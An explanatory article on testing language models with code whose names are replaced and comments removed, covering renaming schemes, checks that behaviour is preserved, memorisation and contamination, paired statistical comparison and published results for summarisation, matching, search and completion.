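# Testing language models on code with meaningless names and no comments

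## What names and comments carry, and why tests remove them

A language model is trained on large amounts of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next. Programmers use these models to write, explain and repair programs, and evaluators want to know what a model relies on when it reads code. One way to test this is to take a working program, replace the names its author chose with meaningless ones, delete the comments, and give the model the same task on both versions. These changes don't affect how the program runs. If the model's score drops by more than chance would explain, the changes caused the drop, but it is hard to work out how.

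A short Python function shows what is at stake. It computes the fee a customer owes for returning something late:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap):
    # State law sets the cap.
    return min(days_late * daily_rate, cap)
```

`late_fee`, `days_late`, `daily_rate` and `cap` are identifiers, names that the programmer chose. Classes and data fields have identifiers too. `def` and `return` are part of the Python language, and `min` is a function that Python supplies, so renaming those would break the program. The line that starts with `#` is a comment, which is text for human readers that Python skips when it runs the program. A docstring is descriptive text in quotation marks at the top of a function or class. Unlike a comment, Python stores it where the running program can read it, so deleting one can occasionally change what a program does.

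Suppose a tester now applies consistent renaming, which means replacing every occurrence of an identifier with the same new name. The last line might become `min(var0 * var1, var2)`. A reader can still work out that the inputs 10, 2 and 15 return 15, because 10 times 2 is 20 and the smaller of 20 and 15 is 15. But the reader can no longer tell what the function is for. The same line could serve a hospital that multiplies a patient's weight by a dose per kilogram and caps the result at a maximum safe dose. Removing the comment also removes the legal reason for the cap, which can't be recovered from the arithmetic. A programmer asked to raise the cap would want to know that reason.

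*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes source code as having two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer does. The natural-language channel, made up mainly of identifiers and comments, explains the program to people, and the computer ignores it. This channel saves readers effort. For example, someone who sees a function named `quicksort` doesn't need to step through the sorting algorithm by hand, provided the name is correct. But names and comments can become wrong when programmers change code without updating them, and the mismatch doesn't affect how the program runs.

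### Why names predict behaviour

Nothing in Python would stop a programmer from calling the fee function `banana`. Few do, and the habit has measurable consequences. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", whatever a programming language permits in theory, and that statistical models can exploit the repetition. They tested the idea with n-gram models, which estimate how likely each token (a word or symbol) is from the few tokens before it, by counting sequences in a body of text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token:

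H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the document and p is the probability the model assigned to each. A score of 8 bits means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits is equivalent to a choice among four. For English text, the score started at about 10 bits and levelled off just under 8 as the models used more context. For ten Java projects with the comments removed, it fell below 2 bits in some cases.

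Java's stricter grammar does not explain the whole gap between Java and English. Hindle and colleagues checked this by training a model on each of ten Java projects and testing it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's. Since all ten share Java's grammar, the extra regularity must come from each project's own vocabulary and habits. The gap also appears in other programming languages. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports a difference of roughly 2 to 5 bits between code and natural language, across five programming languages, three natural languages and several kinds of model.

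Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, gave the idea its usual formulation, the naturalness hypothesis. The hypothesis is that software is a form of human communication with statistical properties like those of natural language, and that toolmakers can use these properties. They attributed the regularity to developers' preference for conventional, familiar code, which is easier to understand and maintain. They also noted that identifiers make up almost 70% of the characters in code. Most of the code text a model is trained on is therefore wording that a programmer could have chosen differently.

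The idea that names predict behaviour goes further than the idea that tokens are predictable, and Hindle and colleagues offered it only as a conjecture. They argued that because programmers repeat themselves, deeper properties of a program usually show up in surface features that are easy to detect. For example, if a program calls three related methods named `open`, `access` and `close` in that order, with `access` inside a loop, the order is evidence, though not proof, of how to use them. They admitted that this was "a leap of faith", but for modern models it has become close to a working assumption. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming test called Face/Off, point out that a model estimating the most probable answer for a piece of code will do better if it uses the words in the identifiers, because in ordinary code those words correlate with behaviour. In many programs, a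 function with "fee" in its name multiplies a rate by a count, and a parameter called `cap` ends up inside a call to `min`. A model that has learned these patterns can guess most of `late_fee` from its first line, and it will usually be right and pass an ordinary test.

Plenty of real code lacks meaningful names or comments. Web developers run their scripts through minifiers, which shorten names to a letter or two so that pages load faster. Obfuscators do the same to keep competitors or analysts from following a program. Security researchers often have only the compiled program, and the code they recover with a decompiler usually lacks the original names and comments. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) uses output from the decompiler Ghidra, which supplies synthetic names whose prefixes encode a type. Some organisations anonymise code before they share it,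 and some programmers use uninformative names such as `data2` or `tmp`.

Shen and colleagues are cautious about applying results from tests with placeholder names, such as `func0` and `var1`, to these cases. Placeholders resemble the names in some of this code, but badly written code has other faults too. Such a test measures how sensitive a model is to the loss of names, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails on the badly named code that companies own.

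### Two ways to earn the same mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Suppose one task is to give the output of `late_fee(10, 2, 15)`, and a model answers 15. The model may have seen this task in training and reproduced the answer. The task is then a memorised example, meaning a particular program or its answer that the model stored. Or the model may have applied a learned regularity, a pattern drawn from many programs that also works on new ones. Here the pattern would be how multiplication and `min` behave. The model gets the same mark either way. A second question with 4 in place of 10 would distinguish the two, since the right answer would be 8 and a stored answer would still be 15, but an ordinary benchmark includes only the first question.

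Researchers have defined memorisation in several ways. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined it as a model emitting training text word for word. They found that this happened more often with larger models, longer prompts, and text that was repeated many times in the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) argues that output alone is weak evidence of memorisation, since a user can coerce a model into producing almost any string. It separates what a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the process that generated the data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in code, where a correct completion can come from either retained data or general learning.

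Showing that a model depends on names does not by itself show that it memorised anything, because the names may instead help it apply a learned regularity. For example, a model may use the word "fee" to predict a rate multiplied by a count, which is a shallow regularity but still a learned one. A model that recalls this exact function from a public repository is using a memorised example.

The worry about memory comes from contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam, where even those who do not memorise the answers will do better than students who never saw them. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects, after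 every leading model it tested reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some items. Newer tests can also be contaminated, because new repositories copy old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) found strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of a set of repositories created after the tested models' reported training cutoffs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, reproduced 19.2% of the code fragments in one benchmark nearly word for word, but found no evidence that memory changed the ranking of models.

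Renaming seems to be an easy way to control for memorization. The renamed program no longer matches the text the model stored, but the task appears to be as hard as before. Many evaluators have therefore taken a lower score on renamed code as a sign that the model was recalling the original.

### Four reasons for a lower score

Memory is only one possible cause. The simplest alternative is that the test removed information the model needed. Nobody could work out the purpose of `late_fee` from `min(var0 * var1, var2)`, so a wrong answer there would reveal no weakness. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives a less clear-cut case, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was asked to summarise a Python class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, it identified the game and described how a player wins. After renaming, it described the grid updates line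 by line and never mentioned a game. Some of the purpose arguably survived in the code, since a grid in which cells count their neighbours is distinctive, and a person who knew Minesweeper might have recognised it.

A grader can also require information that renaming has removed. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in TLA⁺, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. An automatic checker then looked up certain properties by name. In 78 of 111 tasks, the description given to the model left out at least one required name. In the original tasks a model could sometimes guess, because TLA⁺ authors conventionally write `TypeOK` for one common property. In the renamed version of one task, the checker looked for `Octvcq` instead. On the 90 tasks that allowed a comparison, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 percentage points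 when the checker went by names. When it compared behaviour instead, the drop was 3.1 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Most of the drop under name-based checking therefore came from the grading method.

New names can also mislead a model. If a tester renames `late_fee` to `early_discount`, the code still contains everything needed to compute the output, but a model may now explain that the shop rewards customers who pay early. Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, planted a fault in a program for the N-Queens puzzle, the task of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. GPT-4o found the faulty line. The researchers then changed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment claiming that the function counted the queens on the board. This time GPT-4o blamed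 a correct line. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the example doesn't show which one caused the error, and it was not necessarily the variable name. Across the study's 575,000 debugging tasks and nine models, all now old, misleading variable names did the least harm of the behaviour-preserving edits, and inserting code that never runs did the most. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats confidently misreading code with misleading names as a human failure and examines whether models share it.

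Renaming may lower scores by removing a cue to memory, an explanation that interests people who worry about contamination. A model that saw `late_fee` in training together with its test answer may recall the answer from the name, but has to compute it once the name is changed. Le and colleagues proposed this explanation when they saw scores fall on predicting a program's output, a task for which names should not matter. If they are right, renaming should lower a model's scores more on programs it saw in training than on programs it did not. A large drop by itself is weaker evidence of memorisation. Djiré and colleagues, who measure how sharply performance falls under small edits to the input, note that high sensitivity can also mean that the model never learned the underlying pattern well enough to handle a variant.

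Finally, the renamed text may look strange to a model. Variable names like `Octvcq` are rare in natural code, and random strings break into more tokens than ordinary words do, which makes the program longer. Bisharat and colleagues measured this effect by giving further training to two copies of each model, each on a different half of the tasks, so that every task was left out of one copy's further training. When answers were graded by behaviour, renaming lowered scores on the left-out tasks by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and by 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. Only the Qwen drop is clear, because the margin of error for Gemma includes zero. The further training cannot explain a drop on tasks it left out, but the models may have seen some of those tasks in their original training data, which nobody outside the companies fully knows.

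These causes can operate together, and a single score combines their effects. When Opus 4.8 lost 10.4 points under the name-based checker, an evaluator with only the two scores could have attributed the loss to memory, although most of it had other causes.

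## Making the degraded program and measuring the change

To interpret a drop in score, a tester has to know exactly what changed in the program and that the program still does the same thing. *ReCode* (2022), an early test suite of this kind, applied more than 30 kinds of change to docstrings, function names, syntax and formatting. Human reviewers confirmed that over 90% of the altered programs kept their meaning.

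### Renaming schemes

The table shows the fee function under seven schemes, with its comment deleted. Every scheme except scrambling renames consistently, so the function's behaviour doesn't change.

| Scheme | Function and parameters | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap)` | `min(days_late * daily_rate, cap)` |
| Near-synonyms | `overdue_charge(days_overdue, rate_per_day, ceiling)` | `min(days_overdue * rate_per_day, ceiling)` |
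| Placeholder names | `func0(var0, var1, var2)` | `min(var0 * var1, var2)` |
| Look-alike strings | `lIl1(llI1, l1lI, lI1I)` | `min(llI1 * l1lI, lI1I)` |
| Words from an unrelated field | `glucagon(insulin, cortisol, adrenaline)` | `min(insulin * cortisol, adrenaline)` |
| Names from a donor program | `crop_photo(width, zoom, limit)` | `min(width * zoom, limit)` |
| Names swapped within the program | `daily_rate(cap, late_fee, days_late)` | `min(cap * late_fee, days_late)` |
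| Scrambling | `late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap)` | `min(days_late * days_late, daily_rate)` |

Near-synonyms remove very little meaning. The text no longer matches a stored copy word for word, but a reader can still tell that the function charges someone for lateness. Near-synonyms are therefore a useful control, because if scores fall as far with them as with placeholders, the loss of meaning can't be the main cause. Good synonyms are hard to find automatically. Shen and colleagues sampled replacements using CodeBERT, a small model trained on code. They did not search for words that would make the tested model fail, which is what studies of deliberate attacks do. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, look up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and use a random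 five-letter name when no synonym is suitable. Such a lookup can pick the wrong sense, for example by treating "cap" as a hat when it means a limit.

Placeholder names remove the description and keep only the role, so a reader can still tell a function from a variable. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of code search in C and C++, uses placeholders such as `func_a`, `var_b` and `class_d`, and compares them with a second version whose random names hide the role too. Placeholders also remove the relations between names. A reader can see that `late_fee` and `days_late` are related because both contain "late", but placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` have no word in common. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these relations by replacing each part of a name consistently. Its tool splits `QuerySet` into `Query` and `Set`, renames it `LedgerSuite`,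 and then uses `Ledger` for `Query` in every other name that contains it. It also keeps the capitalisation style that programmers use for classes, functions and constants.

One of the schemes of Le and colleagues replaces names with look-alike strings, which describe nothing and are also hard to tell apart. A model that fails on `min(llI1 * l1lI, lI1I)` may have needed descriptive names, or it may have confused one variable with another. The scheme is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of removing meaning alone, although it resembles the output of some obfuscators.

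Real words from an unrelated field are easier to tell apart, but they bring in a topic of their own. Le and colleagues use medical terms, including `adrenaline` and `glucagon` with short suffixes. Whether these count as meaningless depends on the program. They would be clearly irrelevant in a function that draws a chessboard. But the fee function has the same arithmetic as a capped drug dose, so medical names could give a model a believable but false account of it. A tester who wants irrelevant words has to choose the field with the program in mind.

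Names from a donor program deliberately give a false account of the code. Shen and colleagues take names from another program and assign them by kind and order of appearance, so that a function name replaces a function name and the first parameter replaces the first parameter. Because the tester knows what the donor program does, a wrong answer can show whether the model relied on the names. A model that describes the fee function as cropping photographs has followed them, while a model that gives a vague answer may only lack the cues the original names gave. Shen and colleagues did not require the donor's names to be far in meaning from the originals, so a name can fit by accident, as `limit` does for `cap` in the table. Le and colleagues instead choose misleading names to suit each program, for example by calling a summing function `compute_max`. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*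 measures how far each new name is in meaning from the old one, a check that other tests could copy. Its misleading names are much further from the originals than its ordinary replacements are, with little overlap between the two groups.

Swapping names within the program keeps every original word but attaches it to the wrong thing. The swapped fee function still contains "late", "fee", "rate" and "cap", so a model could guess the general topic from these words, but it could not rely on any single name to work out what a value stands for. If a model summarises the swapped version well, that may be partly because knowing the topic is enough to write the summary.

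Unlike the other methods, scrambling replaces each occurrence of a name independently. The scrambled function in the table multiplies the number of days by itself and uses the daily rate as the cap. For the inputs 10, 2 and 15 it returns 2, where the original returns 15. It would be unfair to show a model the scrambled code and ask what the original function returned. Scrambling is useful for testing whether a model's answer depended on the connections between uses of a variable, because it destroys those connections.

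### Which names may change

Consistent renaming is easy to get wrong in a real program. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 28 publications that use code edits meant to preserve behaviour, 25 of which include renaming variables. They took 39 published edits from four of these projects, applied them to C and C++ functions, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. Not all of these edits were renamings. They describe errors in unusual cases that the edits' inventors, who had worked with different sets of programs, don't seem to have considered. For example, one renaming tool overlooked variable names inside blocks of assembly code, the low-level instructions that C programmers sometimes embed in a function.

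The safest names to change are those of local bindings. A binding connects a name to the thing it stands for, and it is local when the code under test creates it, as with a parameter or a variable assigned inside a function. In the fee function, `days_late`, `daily_rate` and `cap` are local. Code elsewhere may still use these names. For example, a Python caller can write `late_fee(days_late=10, daily_rate=2, cap=15)`, which matches each value to a parameter by name. If the tester renames the parameters but misses this call, the program stops with an error.

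Names can also appear as strings. The expression `getattr(billing, "late_fee")` looks up `late_fee` in the object `billing`, but a tool that only follows variables will treat the quoted word as ordinary data. Python's `locals()` function returns a dictionary whose keys are the names of the local variables, so the output of a program that prints it will change after renaming. Some frameworks use the field names of a class as labels in incoming or outgoing data. Mahmud and colleagues point out that such cases are rare at any one place in a program, but one altered copy of a large project contains thousands of edits, so an unsafe rule is likely to be applied to at least one such case.

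A collision happens when the new name already means something else. Suppose the donor program has a parameter called `min`, and the tester gives that name to `cap`. The last line becomes `min(width * zoom, min)`, and Python tries to call a number as if it were a function. Giving two variables the same new name causes a fault that is harder to notice, because assigning to one overwrites the other. The tool therefore has to check each new name against those already in use. It also has to account for scope, the region of the program where a name is valid, because an inner function can have its own `cap` unrelated to the outer one.

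Names from outside the code under test need separate treatment. Chen and colleagues leave Python's keywords and built-in functions alone, along with names that come from other people's libraries. Shen and colleagues do the same in their main test, since a short piece of code may call functions whose definitions it doesn't include. They also tried to hide these external names with an extra line. Applied to the fee function, it would look like this:

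```python
def func0(var0, var1, var2):
    var3 = min
    return var3(var0 * var1, var2)
```

The program behaves the same, and `min` still appears once, but no longer where the program uses it. The added line could also affect accuracy, so Shen and colleagues estimated its effect by inserting a similar block of code that never runs into programs with their original names. For three of four models, the insertion lowered accuracy at matching code to descriptions by less than one percentage point. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the four, it lowered accuracy from 78.27% to 64.00%. Without this control, an evaluator would have attributed the whole effect to the hidden names.

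Very cautious renaming rules can make the test too weak to be useful. Mahmud and colleagues don't rename functions, parameters, loop variables, very short names, variables that receive the result of a call, or variables assigned more than once, among others. Under these rules the fee function would not change. The rules suit the team's aim of editing whole projects without breaking them, but they leave most of the original vocabulary in the code given to the model.

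In this part of their test, Chen and colleagues avoid the trade-off by putting a translator between the model and the project instead of renaming the running program. The model sees the new names in every file and message, and the translator converts the model's commands and edits back to the original names before anything runs. A missed reference can't break the program, because the program keeps its original names. However, the translator could convert a word it should have left alone. To limit this risk, it converts back only names that the model has already seen during that session.

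### Leaks through prompts, tests and text

Even a perfect renaming fails as a test if the old names reach the model some other way, most obviously through the prompt. A question that begins "This function calculates the late fee on an overdue book" restores most of the information that the renaming removed. For code completion, Shen and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and left out the written description of each problem. For tasks that need a description, such as matching code to text, they changed the function's name only where it appeared exactly, which was in 2 of their 600 descriptions, and left the other prose alone.

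Wang and colleagues dealt with the same leak in search queries by instructing the language models that wrote them to describe each function's purpose without using its identifiers. Otherwise a search tool could find `late_fee` by matching the words "late" and "fee", and the test would measure little more than word matching.

Tests can also leak a function's old name, as `assert late_fee(10, 2, 15) == 15` does if the model can read it. If the model can't read it, the test marks a correct answer as wrong because it calls a function that no longer exists. The TLA⁺ tests described earlier had a similar fault, since a checker looked for names the model had no way to know. Shen and colleagues hid the tests from the model and gave the test program the new function name.

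Text inside the program is harder to handle. Suppose the fee function refuses negative values with the message "Late fee cap must be positive". The message is part of the program's output, so changing it would alter the program's behaviour, but leaving it would reveal the function's purpose. A tester can exclude such programs or report their scores separately. File names, folder names and error reports can also reveal the purpose, and Chen and colleagues translate all of them. Comments can leak names too, and removing them causes other problems.

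### A different number of tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Random strings split into more tokens than ordinary words do, so replacing names with random strings makes the input longer and changes its tokens, regardless of any effect on meaning. The size of the change differs between models because each splits text in its own way.

In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) tested this effect almost in isolation. They kept the words in each name and changed only how the words were joined. In one example, `input_clipboard` took three tokens and `inputClipboard` took two. They also added spaces that make no difference to the program. Averaged over nine models, all now old, each of the six changes to name style moved accuracy by less than one percentage point. But across all the style and spacing changes, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched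 from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 6.09% of the altered items. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the switches.

A tester can reduce the problem by counting tokens before and after, and by choosing new names with about as many tokens as the old ones. This matching only works for one model at a time, and names with the same number of tokens may still differ greatly in how often they appear in real code. Testing near-synonyms alongside placeholders helps, because both change the tokens but only placeholders remove the meaning.

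### Checking that the program still works

Parsing takes the least computation of the checks. It shows whether the new text is syntactically valid and catches names that start with a digit or contain a space. Compiling catches more errors in some languages than in others. A C compiler rejects undeclared variables, so it finds most references that the renaming tool missed. Python compiles a function that contains an undefined name and raises an error only when it runs the faulty line.

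The next check compares the syntax trees of the original and degraded programs. A parser turns code into a tree that records its structure. The fee function's tree, for example, contains a call with two inputs, the first of which is a multiplication. In both trees, the tester replaces every name that was allowed to change with a blank. If the trees still differ, the tool altered something other than those names, such as a number or the order of two operations.

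Comparing trees with the names blanked out can miss scrambled programs, because `min(a * b, c)` and `min(a * a, b)` then have identical trees. The tester also has to check bindings by tracing each use of a name to where it was created and confirming that the renamed program has the same connections. Shen and colleagues ran parsing, compiling and binding checks in one experiment, which renamed a single variable in each program. In their main experiment, they completed failed renamings by hand so that every version contained the same 600 samples. Dropping the failures would have left a simpler set than the original, because tools tend to fail on complicated programs.

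Running the altered program is a direct way to check whether its behaviour has changed. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits, one of which renames local variables, at every suitable place in three Python projects. They then ran the projects' own tests, about 43,000 in total, and every test gave the same result as before. The models' task was to repair a fault, so before giving a model an altered program, they also checked that the tests that exposed the fault still failed and that the tests that had passed still did.

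Mahmud and colleagues call this evidence rather than proof, because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a faulty tool writes `min(days_late * cap, cap)` in the fee function, and the only test uses the inputs 10, 2 and 15. The faulty version returns 15, which is the correct answer, so it passes. With 4 days instead of 10, the correct answer is 8, but the faulty version still returns 15. A binding check would have caught the error without running the code. But a binding check won't detect a name inside a quoted string, which a test might.

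### The share of surviving links

None of these checks measures how much a scrambled program has lost. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* proposes a simple measure for that. It defines a link as a pair of places in the original program where a name refers to the same value. After the change, the tester counts how many of those pairs still have matching names:

share of surviving links = (original links whose two ends still have the same name) ÷ (all original links)

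Suppose a function has parameters `a`, `b` and `c` and returns `min(a * b, c)`. Each parameter name occurs twice, once in the parameter list and once in the body, so there are three links. Consistent renaming might change the parameters to `x`, `y` and `z` and the body to `min(x * y, z)`. Every pair still matches, so the share is 3 of 3, or 1.

If the parameters stay the same and the body is scrambled to `min(a * a, b)`, the place that held `a` still holds `a`, so that link is intact. The places that held `b` and `c` now hold `a` and `b`, so the other two links are broken. The share of intact links is 1 of 3, or about 0.33. Chance would produce the same share on average, because a name picked at random from the three matches the other end of its link one time in three.

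Longer programs have more pairs to count, because a name that occurs four times has six. On ten samples of output from the decompiler Ghidra, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* reports that the share of links that survived was 1.000 for consistent renaming and 0.284 for scrambling, against 0.324 expected by chance. The paper also tests a version of scrambling that replaces names only with others that have the same prefix, to keep the type information in Ghidra's prefixes, as in `iVar1` for an integer. This version barely worked because the functions were so small that many names had no other name to swap with. Overall, 0.784 of the links survived, including all of them on six of the ten samples.

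The author recommends requiring this check because the study's first attempt to remove information removed less than intended. The check took forty lines of code.

The measure counts old links that survive but not new ones created by mistake. If a tool gives two different local variables the same new name, every original link still has matching ends and the share is 1, although the program may now be broken. The measure also doesn't cover operations. The scrambled body still contains a multiplication and a call to `min`, which a model might use. A share near chance therefore shows that the tester has cut the links between uses of a variable, but the program may still be informative.

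### Comparing each program with itself

Once both versions are ready, the model does the same task on each. The natural way to compare the results is item by item. Suppose a test has 200 items, and the model gets 160 right before renaming and 144 right after. These numbers are invented, and the full breakdown is as follows:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
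| Right before renaming | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Wrong before renaming | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The score falls from 80% to 72%, a drop of 8 percentage points. Of the 200 items, 30 change from correct to incorrect and 14 change from incorrect to correct, a net loss of 16 items, or 8% of the total. The other 156 items have the same result both times.

The uncertainty in the drop can be calculated from each item's difference, which is 1 if the model was right only before renaming, −1 if it was right only after, and 0 otherwise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such differences when two sets of scores come from the same questions. The standard error, which measures how much the average difference would vary from one sample of items to another, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Here it is about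 3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from about 1.6 to 14.4 points.

An evaluator who treated the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of items would get a standard error of about 4.3 points and an interval from −0.3 to 16.3, which includes zero, so the same results would look inconclusive. The paired comparison is more precise because some programs are harder than others whatever names they use, and comparing each program with itself removes that variation.

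McNemar's test asks whether the changes are lopsided enough to rule out chance. If renaming made no difference, an item that changed would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version of the test, which calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least this uneven. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a common approximation, where b and c are the numbers of items that changed in each direction:

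χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

With 30 and 14, the result is 225 ÷ 44, or about 5.1. The p-value is about 0.02, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if renaming had no effect on average. The p-value doesn't show why the score fell, and it isn't the probability that renaming had no effect.

Both losses and gains are worth reporting. A model that lost 16 items and gained none would show the same 8-point drop as a model whose results changed on 44 items, but its behaviour would be much steadier. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, found a related problem in tools that detect duplicated functionality. Two ways of making the same kind of edit, in the same places and amount, could cause similar overall losses but errors on different programs.

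Some of the 44 changes may have nothing to do with renaming. Most models give varying answers to the same question, so an evaluator should run the original version more than once to see how many answers change without any renaming. Mahmud and colleagues ran each coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, 20 times on the original of every task and once on each of 20 altered versions. Even then, results on a single task had to shift by roughly 25 percentage points before they could tell the change from random variation. Using 20 altered versions also reduces the effect of an unlucky choice of edits.

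Sample size limits how small a change a test can detect. If results change on about a fifth of items, as in the invented example, an evaluator needs more than 900 items to get a confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points. Many renaming tests have far fewer items and report drops of only a few points.

### Related items and repeated tests

The calculation so far treats the 200 items as independent, which they often aren't. Ten functions from one project may share a naming style, a library and a programmer, and renaming may help or hurt all of them together. In that case they provide less information than ten functions from ten projects. The remedy is to group the items by project and add a term for how much the results within a group move together:

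SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here n is the number of items, dᵢ is the difference for item i, d̄ is the average difference, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same project. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for ordinary scores. If items in a project tend to change in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens.

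Even a weak correlation can increase the standard error substantially. Suppose the 200 items come from 20 projects with ten items each, and the correlation between differences in the same project is only 0.1. The squared standard error then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The standard error rises from 3.3 to about 4.5 points, and the interval becomes −0.8 to 16.8, so the drop of 8 points is no longer clearly different from zero. McNemar's test also assumes independence, so its p-value of 0.02 would be too small. Renamed copies of one program are related in the same way and belong in one group.

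Testing many schemes increases the chance of a false positive. With a threshold of 0.05, an average of one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect, and a study with six schemes and five models makes 30 comparisons. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and testing each against its own threshold. With six comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on until one fails. Shen and colleagues used this correction within each model in the experiment that renamed one variable at a time. They also grouped the experiment's 317 variables by project when calculating intervals.

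If the invented p-value of 0.02 were the smallest of six, it would miss the stricter threshold, and none of the six comparisons would count as significant. The same p-value would be significant if it came from the only comparison the evaluator had planned. Evaluators can avoid missing a real effect because of the stricter threshold by choosing one main comparison before they see any results, such as original names against placeholders, and using the other schemes to explain what they find.

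## Choosing a task: which answers depend on names

A wrong answer about renamed code counts against a model only if the code still contains the information needed to answer the question. In the renamed fee function, for example, a reader can still work out the result from the code, but no longer the purpose. The table applies this distinction to some common tasks, using the same function.

| Task | Example question | Does the renamed code settle the answer? |
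|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | What does it return for 10, 2 and 15? | Yes |
| Fault localisation | The charge should never exceed the limit. Which line is wrong? | Yes, if the question describes the intended behaviour |
| Type inference | Does `var0` hold a number or text? | In some programs |
| Completion | Here are the first lines. What comes next? | In some programs |
| Matching and search | Does "works out a late fee" describe this function? | In some programs |
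| Summarisation | What is this function for? | Often not |

A model doesn't need meaningful names to predict a program's output, so their absence doesn't justify a lower score on that task after renaming. Summaries do depend partly on what the names mean, so some of the drop in their scores is unavoidable, and it is hard to tell how much.

### Summaries

Le and colleagues measured the effect on summaries in October 2025, using four models that newer models have since surpassed. They used Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark and solutions to programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench. A class groups data with the functions that work on it, which programmers call methods. GPT-4o graded every summary, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

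For summaries of whole classes, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 86.2 to 66.4. Qwen3-Coder 480B fell from 87.2 to 72.1, and DeepSeek V3 from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores for summaries of single methods fell less, by between 4.3 and 21.3 points. On the competition code, three models' scores fell by between 3.3 and 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 0.7.

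Much of the competition code resembled renamed code from the start, because its variable names have a median length of about two characters, against about eight in ClassEval. Many competition programs also implement a recognisable algorithm. One function, for example, compares the characters at mirrored positions in a string and writes the smaller one in both places. Models described it as turning the string into a palindrome, whatever its variables were called. The two benchmarks differ in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the short names or the familiar algorithms made the summaries stable.

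GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 started with almost the same score for summarising classes, but renaming lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 29 points and DeepSeek V3's by 11. The renamed code therefore seems to have kept a good deal of information about its purpose that GPT-4o failed to use. DeepSeek V3 may also have memorised some of these public classes and recognised them by their structure.

Shen and colleagues also used older models when they tested summarisation and three other tasks in September 2026. In matching, the model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In search, a system ranks many pieces of code against a description. In completion, the model writes the rest of a function from its first lines. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, except in the search row, which is for OpenAI's Text-embedding-3. That model converts code and text into lists of numbers and compares them.

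| Task and measure | Original | Near-synonyms | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, accuracy in % | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Search, mean reciprocal rank | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| Completion, pass@1 in % | 88.19 | 76.38 | 83.85 | 73.22 |

Names taken from a donor program hurt performance the most in every task and for every model in the study. The order of the other schemes is less consistent, for reasons that differ by task.

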